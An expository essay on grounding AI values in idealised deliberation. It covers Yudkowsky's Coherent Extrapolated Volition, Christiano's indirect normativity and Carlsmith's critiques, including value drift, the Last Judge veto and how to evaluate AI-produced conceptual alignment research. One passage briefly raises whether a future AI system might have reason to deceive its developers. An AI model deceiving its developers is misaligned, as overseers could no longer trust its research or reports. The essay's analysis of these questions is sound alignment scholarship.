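Some proposals would base an AI system's values on an imaginary deliberation. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful system should do what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", as far as those wishes agree. Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) describes such a process more exactly, defining the system's goal as whatever a particular person would write down after reflecting for as long as she wanted in a simulated world with enormous computing power. The AI system would act on its best estimate of what she would write, without having to run the simulation.

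If we define the right values as the result of an ideal process, that result is correct by definition, but we may still have described the wrong process, and an AI system may still predict its result inaccurately. Joe Carlsmith's *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) addresses the first problem. It argues that many ways of idealising a person look reasonable, that they may lead her to different values, and that her present attitudes may not single out one of them. For example, she might end up with different values depending on whether she heard the arguments for equality or those for liberty first. If she chooses the process whose result she likes best, she is relying on the judgement that the process was supposed to improve.

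The designers could require each stage of the process to approve the next, but this would not prevent the person from gradually becoming someone else. If each of 100 stages changed a random 2% of her values, only about 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰) would survive unchanged. Each stage could have approved of the next whether she had learned a great deal or slowly lost her mind. In Christiano's version she could consult copies of herself, but the copies would share her blind spots.

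Yudkowsky proposed some warning signs that don't require knowing the correct answers. Spread is high when the system can't predict what people would want, and muddle is high when their wishes would contradict one another. He also used the term distance for how hard it would be to explain the result to people as they are now. Low spread and little muddle are forms of agreement and consistency, so a process that led everyone to the same mistake could have both. Distance is more useful, because people can evaluate a conclusion that can be explained to them. But the case for an idealised process is strongest when it would reach conclusions we couldn't reach ourselves, and those may be the hardest to explain.

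He also considered appointing a Last Judge, who could look at the predicted outcome and veto it but not change it. How far an approved outcome could be trusted would depend on how often such processes produce bad ones. Suppose the judge approves every good outcome and vetoes 90% of bad ones. If half of the outcomes are bad, an approved outcome has about a 9% chance of being bad (0.05/0.55). If 99% are bad, that chance is about 91% (0.099/0.109). The designers would need to know how often the process goes wrong to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

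### Research that no experiment can check

An AI system that worked out what people would value after ideal reflection would be doing philosophy, and someone would have to decide whether its arguments were good. Carlsmith discusses a related problem in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), which concerns research aimed at making AI systems behave as people intend. Some of this research improves a score that anyone can measure, and some resembles ordinary experimental science. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because it includes questions such as whether a future system would have reason to deceive its developers, and there may be no safe experiment that settles them in advance.

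Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it. Reviewers can evaluate the research by reading the argument, looking for counterexamples, and using other AI systems to help find mistakes. They can evaluate the process by studying whether the AI system that wrote the argument is honest and whether its skill in other fields carries over to this one. He suggests that automating empirical research first could help, because it might produce better methods for studying AI systems. People could then use those methods to decide how far to trust the systems' conceptual work.

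Human research already relies on this kind of evaluation. Philosophers assess arguments without experiments, and they find fallacies, hidden assumptions and counterexamples that other philosophers recognize. But experts on AI alignment often disagree about the value of one another's conceptual work, so some of their verdicts are probably mistaken. Training an AI system to satisfy these experts would teach it to reproduce some of their errors.
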